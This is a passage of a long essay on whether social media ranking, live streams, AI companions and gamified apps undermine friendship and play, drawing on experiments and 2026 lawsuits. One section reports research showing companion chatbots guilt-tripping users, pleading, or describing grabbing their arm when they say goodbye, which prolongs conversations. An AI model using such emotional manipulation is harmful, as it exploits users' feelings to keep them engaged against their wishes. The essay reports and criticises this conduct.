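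The judge took the first result as a sign that users don't much want more posts from friends, whatever they say in surveys. But if showing more of them didn't reduce the time users spent, the company could have given people what they said they wanted. Employees whose job was to increase that time had no reason to make the change. The improvement might have been modest, since staff believed there were few extra posts to show.

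The Reels experiment makes the falling share harder to interpret. Suppose a woman spends an hour a day on Instagram, 10 minutes of it (about 17%) on her friends' posts. If Reels adds half an hour, her friends' share drops to 11% even though she still spends 10 minutes on their posts. A study of whether ranking crowds out friends would need to measure the minutes people spend on friends' posts and, preferably, whether they meet those friends in person.

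Ranking could also discourage friends from posting. If a feed shows someone's holiday photograph to fewer people, it gets fewer likes, and that person may not post the next one. *The Economics of Social Media* (Aridor, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2024) describes a Facebook experiment in which doubling the likes and comments people received increased their posting by only 7%, and reports that across studies such effects typically last less than a week. Halving the likes would therefore cut posting by a few percent at most, which is far too little to explain the change by itself. Small effects can add up, however, because each person's posts encourage others to post.

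Much of what people used to post publicly seems to have moved into private messages. The ruling describes people now finding videos in their feeds and sending them to a friend or a group chat. This shift is probably good for friendship by Aristotle's standard, since a joke sent to four close friends involves more mutual goodwill than an announcement to a thousand acquaintances. It also makes a lack of friends' posts in a feed poor evidence that its users lack friends.

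### Likes and followers with nobody behind them

An account can have many followers without any of them being people. In 2018 the New York Times reported, in *The Follower Factory*, that the company Devumi had sold its customers more than 200 million Twitter followers. Devumi had at least 3.5 million automated accounts, so it must have sold the average account dozens of times. Someone who bought 50,000 of these followers could have the same count as a popular person without gaining anyone's goodwill.

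Because followers can be bought, a follower count guarantees little about how many real people follow an account. But the trade in followers doesn't show that people confuse followers with friends. Devumi's customers included actors, athletes and business people who wanted to look influential, and they knew what they were buying. They misled people who saw the count and assumed the followers were real.

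Evidence about how attention affects the person who receives it is more relevant to friendship. Aridor and colleagues describe an experiment on Reddit, a discussion site, in which a researcher added AI-written comments to randomly chosen users' posts. People who received the comments then posted more. Three comments increased posting more than six did, partly because six looked less genuine and drew accusations that the commenters were bots. As the superstimulus argument would predict, signs of interest seem to have encouraged people to post even though no interested person was behind them, but only while people found them believable.

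An experiment on a Chinese video site suggests that people also care who is paying attention to them. Users could send each other "pokes", small nudges to post something. People who saw these pokes made 13% more videos on the first day, and the effect was larger when they already followed the sender. A poke from someone you know can be part of a real friendship. People therefore respond both to attention from friends and to imitations of it, and a like count includes both.

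In 2019 Instagram began an experiment called Project Daisy, which hid the like counts on a user's posts from other users. Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman (2021) report in the Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls* that, according to an internal slide, overall measures of well-being did not change. Executives still argued that hiding the counts would make the company look as if it cared about its users, and in 2021 Instagram and Facebook offered it as an option.

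This result is evidence against the idea that public like counts make people unhappy, but it is a weak test of value capture because people in the test could still see the likes on their own posts. A teenager who judged her friendships by that number would still have checked it, and would have lost only the ability to compare it with her classmates' numbers. The well-being measures also would not have detected any change in how she treated her friends.

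### What the courts decided

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). Zuckerberg had testified in the case. The day before the verdict, a New Mexico jury had decided against Meta in a separate case. The Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that a judge refused to overturn the verdict in June.

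In July, Meta appealed a jury's finding that it designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

A negligence verdict in a civil case means the jurors thought it more likely than not that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure harmed someone. The woman's claim concerned her mental health, so the jurors did not have to decide whether Instagram had weakened her friendships or whether her friendships there were real.

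The verdict is also compatible with the tiny average effects in the experiments. A landlord who knew about a loose stair can be liable to a visitor who breaks a leg on it, even if it trips only one visitor in a thousand. Similarly, a product can seriously harm a few teenagers while making little difference to most adults, and the experiments by Allcott and colleagues included only adults. It is therefore a mistake to cite those averages as proof that the jury was wrong, or the verdict as proof that social media harms most of its users.

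In August Meta settled with a group of US states, cutting short a federal trial in California at which Zuckerberg was due to testify. Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) puts the settlement at $17 billion, though an $18 billion figure has also circulated. A settlement is weaker evidence than a verdict, because a company may pay to avoid the risk and publicity of a trial whether or not the claims are true.

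Under one of the terms, Meta will hide like counts by default for teenagers. Few people change a default, so this should reach far more teenagers than the option to hide them that Instagram introduced in 2021. Project Daisy gives little reason to expect that it will improve their mood. It could still change what they post and for whom, which researchers could find out by asking teenagers about their friends as well as their mood.

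Later cases have added little on friendship. In October, Meta settled with a teenager during another trial over depression and eating disorders, so the jury never decided her claims against the company (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026). The year's largest award, $25 billion from a New Mexico jury, was for misleading consumers about privacy (Global News, *Meta ordered to pay US$25B after jury says it misled consumers*, 2026).

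## Whether streamers and AI companions take the place of friends

People now spend most of their time on Instagram watching strangers, and they can come to feel that they know some of them. In *Social Media Is Now Parasocial Media*, the researcher danah boyd (2026) argues that this has changed what social media is, since users are far more likely to scroll than to post. Mishra's *From Spectator to Specimen* reports that boyd calls parasocial bonds with influencers "a type of trickster" because they are emotionally intense but lack the reciprocity of real relationships.

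Live streams offer a little of that reciprocity, since a streamer can read a viewer's comment aloud. AI companions (chatbots that companies market as friends, partners or confidants) answer every message.

### What Horton and Wohl thought was missing

Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl introduced the idea in a 1956 essay based on their observations of radio and television hosts. They noticed that when a host speaks directly to the audience and seems to adjust to its reactions, people tend to react as he expects. They called this "simulacrum of conversational give and take" parasocial interaction, as Hippel (2003) recounts in *Parasoziale Interaktion*, a German survey of the concept. AURA Lab's *Parasocial interaction* gives the example of a viewer who talks back to a newsreader, misses him when he is on holiday and may grieve when he retires.

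A viewer can leave whenever she likes and has little responsibility for keeping the relationship going. Horton and Wohl thought this freedom differed only in degree from what people have in ordinary company, and considered the lack of real mutuality the decisive difference. A viewer can choose among the relationships on offer but can't influence them, and the host has to guess how anyone is responding.

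Horton and Wohl saw parasocial bonds as a normal result of television that usually added to people's social lives and replaced them only in extreme cases. Hippel complains that many later researchers defined these bonds by the extreme case. One questionnaire he criticizes includes a question about whether people would like to meet their favourite newscaster in person, which is a wish for ordinary social contact. Lonely people may say yes simply because they want company, so a correlation between loneliness and scores on such a questionnaire is poor evidence that television replaces friends.

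### What a live stream sells

Schramm explains in *Parasocial Interactions and Relationships* that television is one-sided because viewers' reactions can't reach the performer. Live streaming lets viewers respond in a chat beside the picture, and the streamer can answer within seconds.

She can't answer everyone, though. If 3,000 people are watching and each types one message every ten minutes, she gets 300 messages a minute. If she answers five a minute, each message has a 1 in 60 chance of a reply, so a viewer can expect one reply for every ten hours he watches. With 30 viewers, she would get three messages a minute and could answer them all.

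Streaming sites sell ways to get noticed sooner. On YouTube, a viewer can pay to highlight his message in colour and pin it above the chat, and a larger payment keeps it there longer. On Twitch, the best-known site for game streams, many streamers use software that reads paid messages aloud during the broadcast. Viewers can also subscribe to a channel for a monthly fee, which Twitch shares with the streamer. A badge beside a subscriber's name shows how long he has subscribed, and streamers often thank new subscribers by name.

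Streamers have a financial reason to make viewers feel noticed. Viewers pay them through subscriptions and paid messages, and advertisers and sponsors pay according to how many people watch. A streamer who thanks a viewer for a $20 message may well be grateful, but the viewer can't easily tell whether she would have answered him without the money. His two-year badge shows that he has paid for two years, but she may still know nothing about him.

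### Substitute or supplement

Someone who watches three hours of streams every night may be doing so instead of seeing friends, or because he has no friends to see. If streams are a substitute for friends, people who start watching more should see their friends less and become lonelier, and people who stop should see them more. If streams are a supplement, people should watch more after they become lonely, feel better for it, and see their friends as often as before. Both hypotheses predict that a survey taken at a single point in time will find that lonely people watch more, so this finding can't show which is right.

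Both could also be true over different periods. Loneliness is a little like hunger, an unpleasant feeling that gets people to look for what they lack. A stream that relieves it may help someone through a bad week but leave them with less reason to call anyone afterward.

Derrick, Gabriel and Hugenberg's *Social Surrogacy* (2009) reports the classic experiments on this, which concern favourite television programmes. People reported turning to these programmes when they felt lonely, and feeling less lonely while watching. Threats to a close relationship usually lower people's mood and self-esteem and make them feel rejected. In one experiment, thinking about a favourite programme protected people against these effects, but thinking about a programme they didn't especially like did not. The experiments show that television can comfort people, which is consistent with both hypotheses. The researchers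 did not track whether anyone saw more or less of their friends.

Hilvert-Bruce and colleagues surveyed more than 2,000 Twitch users in *Social Motivations of Live-Streaming Viewer Engagement on Twitch* (2018). The motives that helped explain viewers' engagement included meeting new people, a sense of community and a lack of support in offline life. People who preferred channels with fewer than 500 viewers cared more about the social side than those who preferred larger ones, perhaps because they had a better chance of a reply. The link with a lack of support suggests that loneliness draws some people to streams, but a single survey can't show whether watching then makes them more or less lonely.

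A better test would be to pay regular viewers to stop watching for a month, as economists did with Facebook users, and count how often they see friends. Researchers have now run a similar experiment with AI assistants, and others have compared chatbots directly with human company.

### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

A popular streamer doesn't have time to talk with every viewer individually. Mishra points out that an influencer with ten million followers can't have ten million private relationships, but a chatbot can hold a million private conversations at once. Instagram has been testing automated versions of its own influencers to provide that kind of contact.

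*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the best evidence for AI companions. In one experiment, people rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after spending 15 minutes with a chatbot, with another participant, on YouTube or doing nothing.

| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
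| Chatbot that people believed was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as a conversation with another person did, but that person was a stranger. The change among the 37 YouTube viewers was not statistically significant, though with so few people the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The viewers also chose what to watch, so they may not have watched a streamer they were fond of.

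The same team then had 314 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, while 362 others only reported how lonely they felt. Loneliness fell by an average of 5.9 points during each session. It also fell gradually over the week, but about as fast among the people who had no chatbot.

In a further experiment, 1,381 people used one of three chatbots built on the same language model. A caring, friendly version reduced loneliness by 8.7 points, compared with 2.1 for a formal version that offered no emotional responses. The third version could only do simple tasks such as arithmetic, and made no difference to loneliness. Users of the caring version gave it 71 out of 100 for making them feel heard, compared with 25 for the formal one. The versions differed in little except their instructions and the labels on the screen. This is encouraging if lonely people need to feel heard, but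 less so if that feeling matters mainly as a sign that somebody cares.

### Weeks and months

A longer trial gave a less favourable result. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes how Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted a fellow student they didn't know, some chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal. Students who texted a person became about 9% less lonely, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam reduced loneliness no more than the journal did, although it eased negative moods.

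Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to show empathy in return to a person. Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it. A simpler explanation is that the human partner was a new acquaintance at the same university, whom the student might later meet. Students with human partners were also the most likely to keep up the routine after the study ended.

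The trial is evidence that a companion can't do what a new acquaintance does. It doesn't support the substitution hypothesis, because the chatbot didn't make anyone lonelier. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, adds that students have many opportunities to meet people and companions could be more valuable to isolated people, such as elderly adults.

In a larger four-week trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal subjects, impersonal subjects or a free choice of subject. On average, people ended the month slightly less lonely but socialized slightly less. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season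 or the holidays could explain both changes.

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. But people chose how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might talk to ChatGPT more and see friends less, without either causing the other. The research questions the team registered in advance were about the chatbot's voices and the subjects of conversation.

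Those had only small effects. People using the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text users. They were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time, though the advantage faded among heavy users. This comparison is hard to interpret because the voice changed how long people talked, so comparing people with equal times loses some of the benefit of random assignment.

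*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a site where people talk to chatbots that play characters. It surveyed 439 of them again about a year later, which is a more realistic period for judging a relationship. People who used the chatbots more intensively at first went on to use them more for companionship and confide in them more. At the second survey, heavier users spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

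The substitution hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the survey can't establish that substitution caused it. Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only at the second survey, so that time may have been low all along. The relationship was also weak, since an extra standard deviation of chatbot use went with only about 0.17 standard deviations less time with people. An earlier survey, *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), found that heavier users had smaller social networks, but it left open whether they had withdrawn from people or had turned to chatbots because they already had few social ties.

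The clearest experimental sign of substitution comes from people who mostly weren't using AI for company. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for one day or two weeks, and blocked 36 of these services in their browsers. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3% of their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection.

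Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations and had more in-person contact, by 0.18. They worked about as many hours as before. Two weeks after they could use AI again, they were still less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.16. Their mood hadn't improved, whereas four weeks without Facebook had improved people's mood without clearly changing their loneliness. Measuring only mood would have missed the effect of giving up ChatGPT.

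Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking a chatbot. A call to ask how long to roast a chicken can easily turn into a half-hour conversation about the family, and a chatbot that answers the question removes the reason for the call. If the result holds up, this is a real social cost, but it differs from the critics' charge that people accept an imitation of friendship, since the chatbot here doesn't imitate a friend. The result calls for some caution because participants knew what they had given up, and 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group.

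### How companion apps respond to goodbyes

Most companion apps earn money from subscriptions, extra purchases or advertisements, so their makers benefit when people stay longer. Users often say goodbye before leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found goodbyes in 11% to 23% of conversations across three datasets, and in more than half of some of the longest conversations.

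To find out how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye, researchers had a language model play the user. It exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six popular apps. Across five of the apps, the companion put emotional pressure on the user in 37% of its replies, for example by complaining that the user was leaving too soon or describing its character physically holding the user back. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. There were no such replies on the sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, which is a company with a legal commitment to a social purpose. Flourish was also the only one of the six that sold no premium extras.

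The contrast with Flourish suggests that commercial incentives matter, but the audit can't show that anyone designed or trained the other apps to be clingy. A language model playing a jealous lover may produce clingy replies simply because jealous lovers in fiction talk that way.

De Freitas and his co-authors then tested the effects of such replies. They had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye, then gave each person one of six replies. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

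| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time (seconds) | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| A hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| A demand for an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| A complaint that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| A plea that the companion needs the user | 42 | 0.9 |

Every kind of pressure worked, and enjoyment didn't explain why. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, while anger led people to send more messages without staying much longer. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. People repeated that they wanted to leave in 75% of them and replied politely in 43%, as they might to a person whose feelings they had hurt.

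On the revealed-preference view, the extra 82 seconds that the hint produced would show that people valued the conversation. A company that compared the six replies by time spent would choose the hint, but it might not profit in the long run. A final experiment found that these tactics made people more inclined to abandon the app and criticize it to others.

Companions may still be easier to give up than these results suggest. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for three weeks. At a follow-up four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming.

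### Closer to friendship, or a better imitation

People who think companions come closer to friendship can point out that a companion's replies depend on what the user writes, a responsiveness Horton and Wohl found lacking in television. Some companions also remember earlier conversations, and might ask a user how her interview went. A companion might even detect from a man's messages that he is frightened before he has admitted it to himself, as Cocking and Matthews expect a close friend to do. For somebody with no one to talk to, the alternative is an empty evening. In the 15-minute experiment, people who talked to a chatbot became less lonely, while people who did nothing became lonelier.

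The psychologist Nicholas Epley thinks this misses what matters. He told Fortune (2026) that talking to a chatbot doesn't give people the sense of being known by another person, because "in the end, there's nothing there". If he is right, a companion can't wish its user well, as a friend does. The user may sincerely wish it well, but she can never help the companion, because nothing she does could make its life go better. Li suspects that the students who talked to Sam lacked this chance to help. The argument would be much weaker if an AI system had interests of its own, and philosophers disagree about whether one could.

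Training an AI companion to increase engagement creates a problem even if the system has an inner life. A friend who wants the best for someone will tell her to go to bed when she has an exam in the morning, and will be pleased to hear that she has met somebody. Training that rewards whatever keeps her talking tends to discourage both responses. It may also produce a companion that seems more caring than a friend, since appearing to care is a good way to hold people's attention.

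Defenders of AI companions can reply that the problem is what the products are optimized for, and the example of Flourish suggests that a company can at least let people leave without pressuring them to stay. Zhang and colleagues go further and suggest companions that join a user's conversations with family or friends and support those relationships. Either change would make the product better for its users. But a chatbot that needs nothing from its user and is good at encouraging her to call her sister is more like a considerate helpline than a friend.

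An engagement-trained companion is therefore better described as an improved imitation of friendship than as something close to it. It responds to people, which television couldn't do, and makes them feel heard, but it gives them nobody to care for and may work against their other relationships. Whether it is bad to have one is a separate question. The trials mostly recruited students and people who take surveys online, so they provide little evidence about a housebound widower who would otherwise speak to no one all day. A companion that makes his evenings easier could be worth having, provided it doesn't make him less likely to let visitors in.

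## Whether points, badges and compulsive casual games leave play hollow

In July 2010 Ian Bogost, a game designer and academic, released Cow Clicker, a Facebook game that he had tried to make worthless. He was mocking FarmVille, a hit game in which people tended virtual crops and sent their friends notices about them. According to Tyler (2015), in *Cows, Clicks, Ciphers and Satire*, Bogost summed up such games as "you click on a cow, and that's all you do" and built his own in three days.

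Bogost's *Cow Clicker* describes a game in which each player got a picture of a cow and could click on it once every six hours. Each click earned one point, also called a click. Players could announce their clicks on Facebook and add friends' cows to their own pasture, which brought in more points. They could also skip the six-hour wait or get a fancier cow by paying in "mooney", a currency they could buy with real money.

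Bogost had four complaints about the games he was copying:

- They turn friends into resources, useful to the player for points and to the company for spreading the game.
- They rely on compulsion. Other games do so too, but he thought these often existed for nothing else.
- The playing is optional. The moves are rote, and people can pay to skip even those.
- They spoil time away from the game, because players worry about what they are missing.

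He was not complaining that these games were easy or that they weren't really games. He thought people who zone out with Solitaire or Bejeweled, a gem-matching puzzle, get something "earnest and, at times, profound" from it.

### The people who liked clicking cows

About 50,000 people played Cow Clicker. PJ Vogt, who covered it for the radio programme *On the Media*, reports that many of the first players understood the joke but drifted away, and that those who remained either missed it or didn't mind. These remaining players asked for new cows, wrote cow poetry and printed T-shirts. One woman drew portraits of the friends she had made there.

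A player named Cindy Barrett told Vogt that she got hooked because her brother kept beating her, about 12 clicks a week to her 10. She befriended the top players, learned their methods and had about 200 clicks within a day. But Bogost told Kotaku that many of his serious players "just like clicking a cow".

Bogost enjoyed the attention at first, then noticed that he was worrying about his players when he was away from the game, much as they worried about their cows. He tried to put them off by adding a chance that a click would cost a player some mooney, and by charging about $20 for a copy of the free cow that faced the other way, but people still bought the cow.

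In 2011 Ian Bogost started a countdown to a "Cowpocalypse" in his game Cow Clicker. Each player's click took thirty seconds off the clock, he explained in a post on Game Developer, and players paid about $700 to add time before it ran out that September. All the cows disappeared, but the game kept running. When one player complained that it was no longer much fun, Bogost answered that it hadn't been much fun before. Some people went on clicking the patch of grass where a cow had been.

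The designer Raph Koster, a friend of Bogost's, thought Bogost had drawn the wrong lesson from Cow Clicker. In *Thoughts on Cow Clicker* (2010), Koster argues that the players had built something of their own on top of the game, and that there was "a whiff of worrisome elitism" in being troubled that they enjoyed it.

Barrett's story supports Koster. She had a goal, a rival, and a rule that slowed them both down, which is all that Suits's definition of a game requires. She also made friends. But she and her brother supplied most of what was good about their contest, and they could have had it with almost any game that kept score. The story shows that people can play well even with poor software, but it doesn't show that this software was any good.

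Players who kept clicking on the empty grass after the cows had gone may have done so out of compulsion, since the cow had been the only thing in the game to look at. But clicks still counted, so competitive players had as much reason to click as before, and some people may have found it funny. Nobody asked enough players why they clicked to know which explanation was most common.

### Points without a game

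By 2011 consultants were selling companies the idea that points and badges would make customers and employees as keen as gamers. Margaret Robertson, a game designer, had already objected in a 2010 blog post quoted by Technoccult. She said gamification took "the thing that is least essential to games" and treated it as the core of the experience. Coffee shops and primary schools also use points to help people track their progress, but nobody thinks a loyalty card is a game. In her view, games are absorbing because players' decisions change what happens. She proposed calling the practice "pointsification" and thought some activities would benefit from it.

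Bogost was harsher in *Gamification is Bullshit*, a statement to a symposium that year. He accepted that gamifiers got games wrong but thought they didn't care, because points are easy to sell and to add to anything. He suggested calling gamification "exploitationware".

Robertson is surely right that points don't turn an activity into a game, but that doesn't mean they make the activity worse. Gym members who earn badges are still exercising, and the badges might be harmless decoration. To show that gamification hollows out an activity, critics need evidence that people come to care less about the activity itself. Psychologists have been looking for such an effect since the early 1970s.

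### When a reward reduces interest

In 1973 Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett published an experiment with 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some children a "Good Player" certificate for drawing, surprised others with the same certificate afterwards, and gave the rest nothing. A week or two later, teachers put the pens out during free play, with no certificates on offer.

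| Group | Share of free time spent drawing |
|---|---|
| Expected a certificate | 8.6% |
| Got a certificate as a surprise | 18.1% |
| Got no certificate | 16.7% |

The surprise certificate did no damage, so the harm came from drawing *in order to* get one. Lepper and his colleagues thought that the children had inferred their own motives from the situation. A child who draws for a certificate concludes that the certificate is why she draws, so she has less reason to draw once there are none. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan argue instead that a promised reward feels controlling, which takes away some of the satisfaction of choosing to do something. *The role of rewards in motivation* (Bardach and Murayama, 2025) mentions a third possibility, that an activity seems dull by contrast just after the rewards stop.

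Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan combined 128 such experiments in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999). Most measured what people chose to do after the rewards stopped, and many also recorded how interesting people said the task was. The table gives the effects in standard deviations and pairs each kind of reward with a rough equivalent in an app.

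| Kind of reward | Equivalent in an app | Effect on free choice | Effect on stated interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| For taking part | Points for opening a lesson | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| For finishing | A badge for completing it | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| For doing well | A badge for a high score | −0.28 | No clear effect |
| Praise or positive feedback | "You've mastered the past tense" | +0.33 | +0.31 |

If points and badges work like the rewards in these experiments, an app that rewards people for turning up does the most damage. But a badge can work like the praise in the last row if the user takes it as information about how well she is doing.

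Other psychologists disputed how far the finding extends. Judy Cameron and David Pierce concluded in 1994 that the harm was limited and easy to avoid. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, called that analysis seriously flawed. In a new analysis, *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001) found that rewards tied to how well people performed either raised later interest or left it unchanged, and that rewards increased interest in tasks people found dull. But they found harm when the task was interesting and the reward was tangible, promised in advance and only loosely connected to performance. The two sides therefore agree about cases like the children with the pens, and disagree mostly about rewards for doing well.

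The experiments cover a narrow range of activities. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* points out that virtually all of them used simple tasks, such as puzzles and drawing, and that researchers chose tasks or participants so that interest would be high from the start. The 1973 study, for example, recruited only the keenest half or so of the children. This selection makes sense because people can lose interest only in something that already interests them, but it means the result applies much better to gamified hobbies than to gamified tasks that people had little interest in to begin with, such as filing expense claims.

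Bardach and Murayama think both camps can be right about different stages of learning. Someone with no interest in Roman history won't discover that she likes it until something gets her to start, and a badge might do that. As she learns more, she notices gaps in her knowledge, sees why the subject matters and finds new material easier to follow, all of which give her reasons to go on without a badge. By then, further badges may get in the way. If Bardach and Murayama are right, a good educational app would phase out its points as people became interested, but a firm that judges its app by daily use has good reason to keep them.

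### Doing more and valuing more

A gamified app can get people to do more of something without making them value it more. Researchers can measure how much people do while points are offered, how much they do after the points are removed, and what they say about the activity. Company figures usually cover only the first.

Elisa Mekler, who had described the worry about stifled motivation in *Gamification Considered Harmful?*, later tested it with three colleagues. They asked people online to write descriptive tags for pictures, and randomly gave some participants points, levels or a leaderboard. In the results, published in 2017, people with any of these wrote more tags than people without, but they enjoyed the task no more or less and didn't feel more competent at it. The experiment is evidence against the idea that points always spoil an activity, though people may not have found much enjoyment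 in tagging pictures for strangers to begin with.

In 2015, Michael Hanus and Jesse Fox reported a study that followed about 80 students in two university classes over a 16-week term. The classes had the same curriculum, but one also used badges and a leaderboard. Students in that class became less motivated and less satisfied over the term than students in the other, and those who lost motivation tended to do worse in the final exam. Critics of gamification often cite this study, but it compared only two classes and didn't assign students to them at random, so a livelier group in one class could account for some of the difference. It also can't show whether the harm came from the badges or from the leaderboard, which, unlike a badge, shows most students that they are behind.

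Michael Sailer and Lisa Homner's 2020 meta-analysis found that gamification improved learning by 0.49 standard deviations, motivation by 0.36 and behaviour, such as taking part, by 0.25. The gain in learning would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 69th percentile. It was also the only gain that held up in the most rigorous studies, so the evidence that gamified lessons improve learning is stronger than the evidence that people come to like them.

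Almost none of these trials can show which part of a gamified course worked. Bardach and Murayama complain that researchers usually compare a plain version with one that adds points, badges, teams, stories and competition all at once. If people learned more because of the stories and teamwork, Robertson could fairly cite the results in support of her view. Bardach and Murayama also describe a rare study of what happens when the rewards stop. Removing pay reduced people's interest in a task and removing points and feedback did not, but the difference between the two was too uncertain to rely on.

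Streaks have become the most familiar form of gamification. In seven studies published in 2023, Jackie Silverman and Alixandra Barasch found that people were more likely to continue a behaviour when an app's record showed an unbroken streak than when it showed a broken one, even if they had done the same things. People treated keeping the streak as a goal in its own right, which makes the finding directly relevant to value capture. A broken streak discouraged them less if they could repair it, and more if they blamed themselves for breaking it.

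This is better evidence for Nguyen's argument than anything about law schools, because it comes from experiments on the kind of number an app displays. But it doesn't show value capture in his sense, since a person may do one more lesson to save a streak without letting the streak dominate her thinking about languages.

Jackson Shuttleworth, who ran the team responsible for Duolingo's streak, said in a 2024 podcast interview that the company had run more than 600 experiments on it in four years. Users once had to reach a daily goal to extend a streak. When the company let any single lesson count, more people came back. The change made a long streak weaker evidence of learning, and it let Martin, the reviewer who raced through the easiest lessons before midnight, keep his going. But someone who would otherwise have given up may now do five minutes of Spanish a day, which is better than nothing.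 Whether the streak helped or harmed her depends on what she would have done without it, which can't be inferred from the length of her streak.

### How casual games keep people playing

Gamified apps borrow the scorekeeping of games, while casual games usually have the game as well. Critics of sweet-matching games such as Candy Crush mostly object to what surrounds the puzzle:

- **Timers.** A Candy Crush player has five lives and loses one each time she fails a level. A new life takes half an hour to arrive, unless she pays or asks a friend for one.
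- **Near misses.** The game shows her when she was one or two moves short of finishing, and offers to sell her a few extra moves at that point.
- **Variable rewards.** Prizes arrive unpredictably. Animals in laboratories keep pressing a lever for a long time on such a schedule, because a run of failures is no sign that the rewards have stopped.
- **Random paid rewards.** The player pays for a chance at an item, without knowing what she will get. These are often called loot boxes.

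Paying for random rewards can quickly become expensive. Suppose a player wants a character that has a 1% chance of appearing each time she pays $3. On average, she will need 100 attempts, or $300. But about 37% of players will still not have the character after 100 attempts (0.99^100), and about 13% will not have it after 200 attempts, at a cost of $600.

Designers can test how strong to make these features. The makers of Cookie Cats, a puzzle game, tested when to introduce a gate, which makes players wait or pay before they can go on. They put the first gate at level 30 for half of about 90,000 new players and at level 40 for the rest. A week later, 19.0% of the players with the earlier gate were playing, compared with 18.2% of those with the later one.

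The most likely explanation is that people tire of a puzzle if they play it for too long at once. A break may make it more enjoyable, in which case the gate helped players slightly. The gate may also have left them with the nagging sense of unfinished business that Bogost complained about, but the company would keep it at level 30 either way.

In a 2017 paper, researchers at Electronic Arts, a large games company, described software that adjusts how hard a level is for each player. It treats her progress as a series of states, such as a third attempt at level 12, and estimates the chance that she will win, try again or quit from each. It then picks the difficulty that should keep her in the game longest. In live games, the software raised engagement by up to 9% without affecting revenue.

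Hurka thinks difficulty makes success in a game an achievement, and here an optimizer sets the difficulty to prolong play. A considerate designer would also adjust difficulty, since a player who is bored or stuck isn't having much fun, and might often choose the same level as the optimizer. But when a player has had enough, the designer would let her stop, while the optimizer would search for whatever chance of winning makes her try again. She also can't tell whether she finally beat level 12 because she had improved or because the software had made it easier.

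### Slot machines and near misses

The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll described a far more advanced case, machine gambling, in *Addiction by Design* (2012), based on years of research among gamblers and designers in Las Vegas. Regular players told her they wanted to stay in what they called the machine zone, a trance in which time, money and other people stopped mattering. They weren't playing to win, and jackpots irritated some of them by interrupting their play. Designers tried to increase "time on device" by building machines that returned small amounts often enough to make a player's money last.

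If any popular product counts as hollow play, gambling machines do. The gamblers Schüll studied fail Nguyen's test of playing for the struggle more completely than any phone-game player, because they didn't want to win and had nothing to struggle with. Many also wanted to stop.

Phone games share several techniques with slot machines, but that doesn't prove they produce the same state. In 2017, Chanel Larche, Natalia Musielak and Mike Dixon looked for evidence by recording 60 keen Candy Crush players for half an hour each. Near misses raised players' heart rates more than ordinary losses did. Players rated near misses the most frustrating outcome, yet felt a stronger urge to keep playing after them than after any other outcome, including a win.

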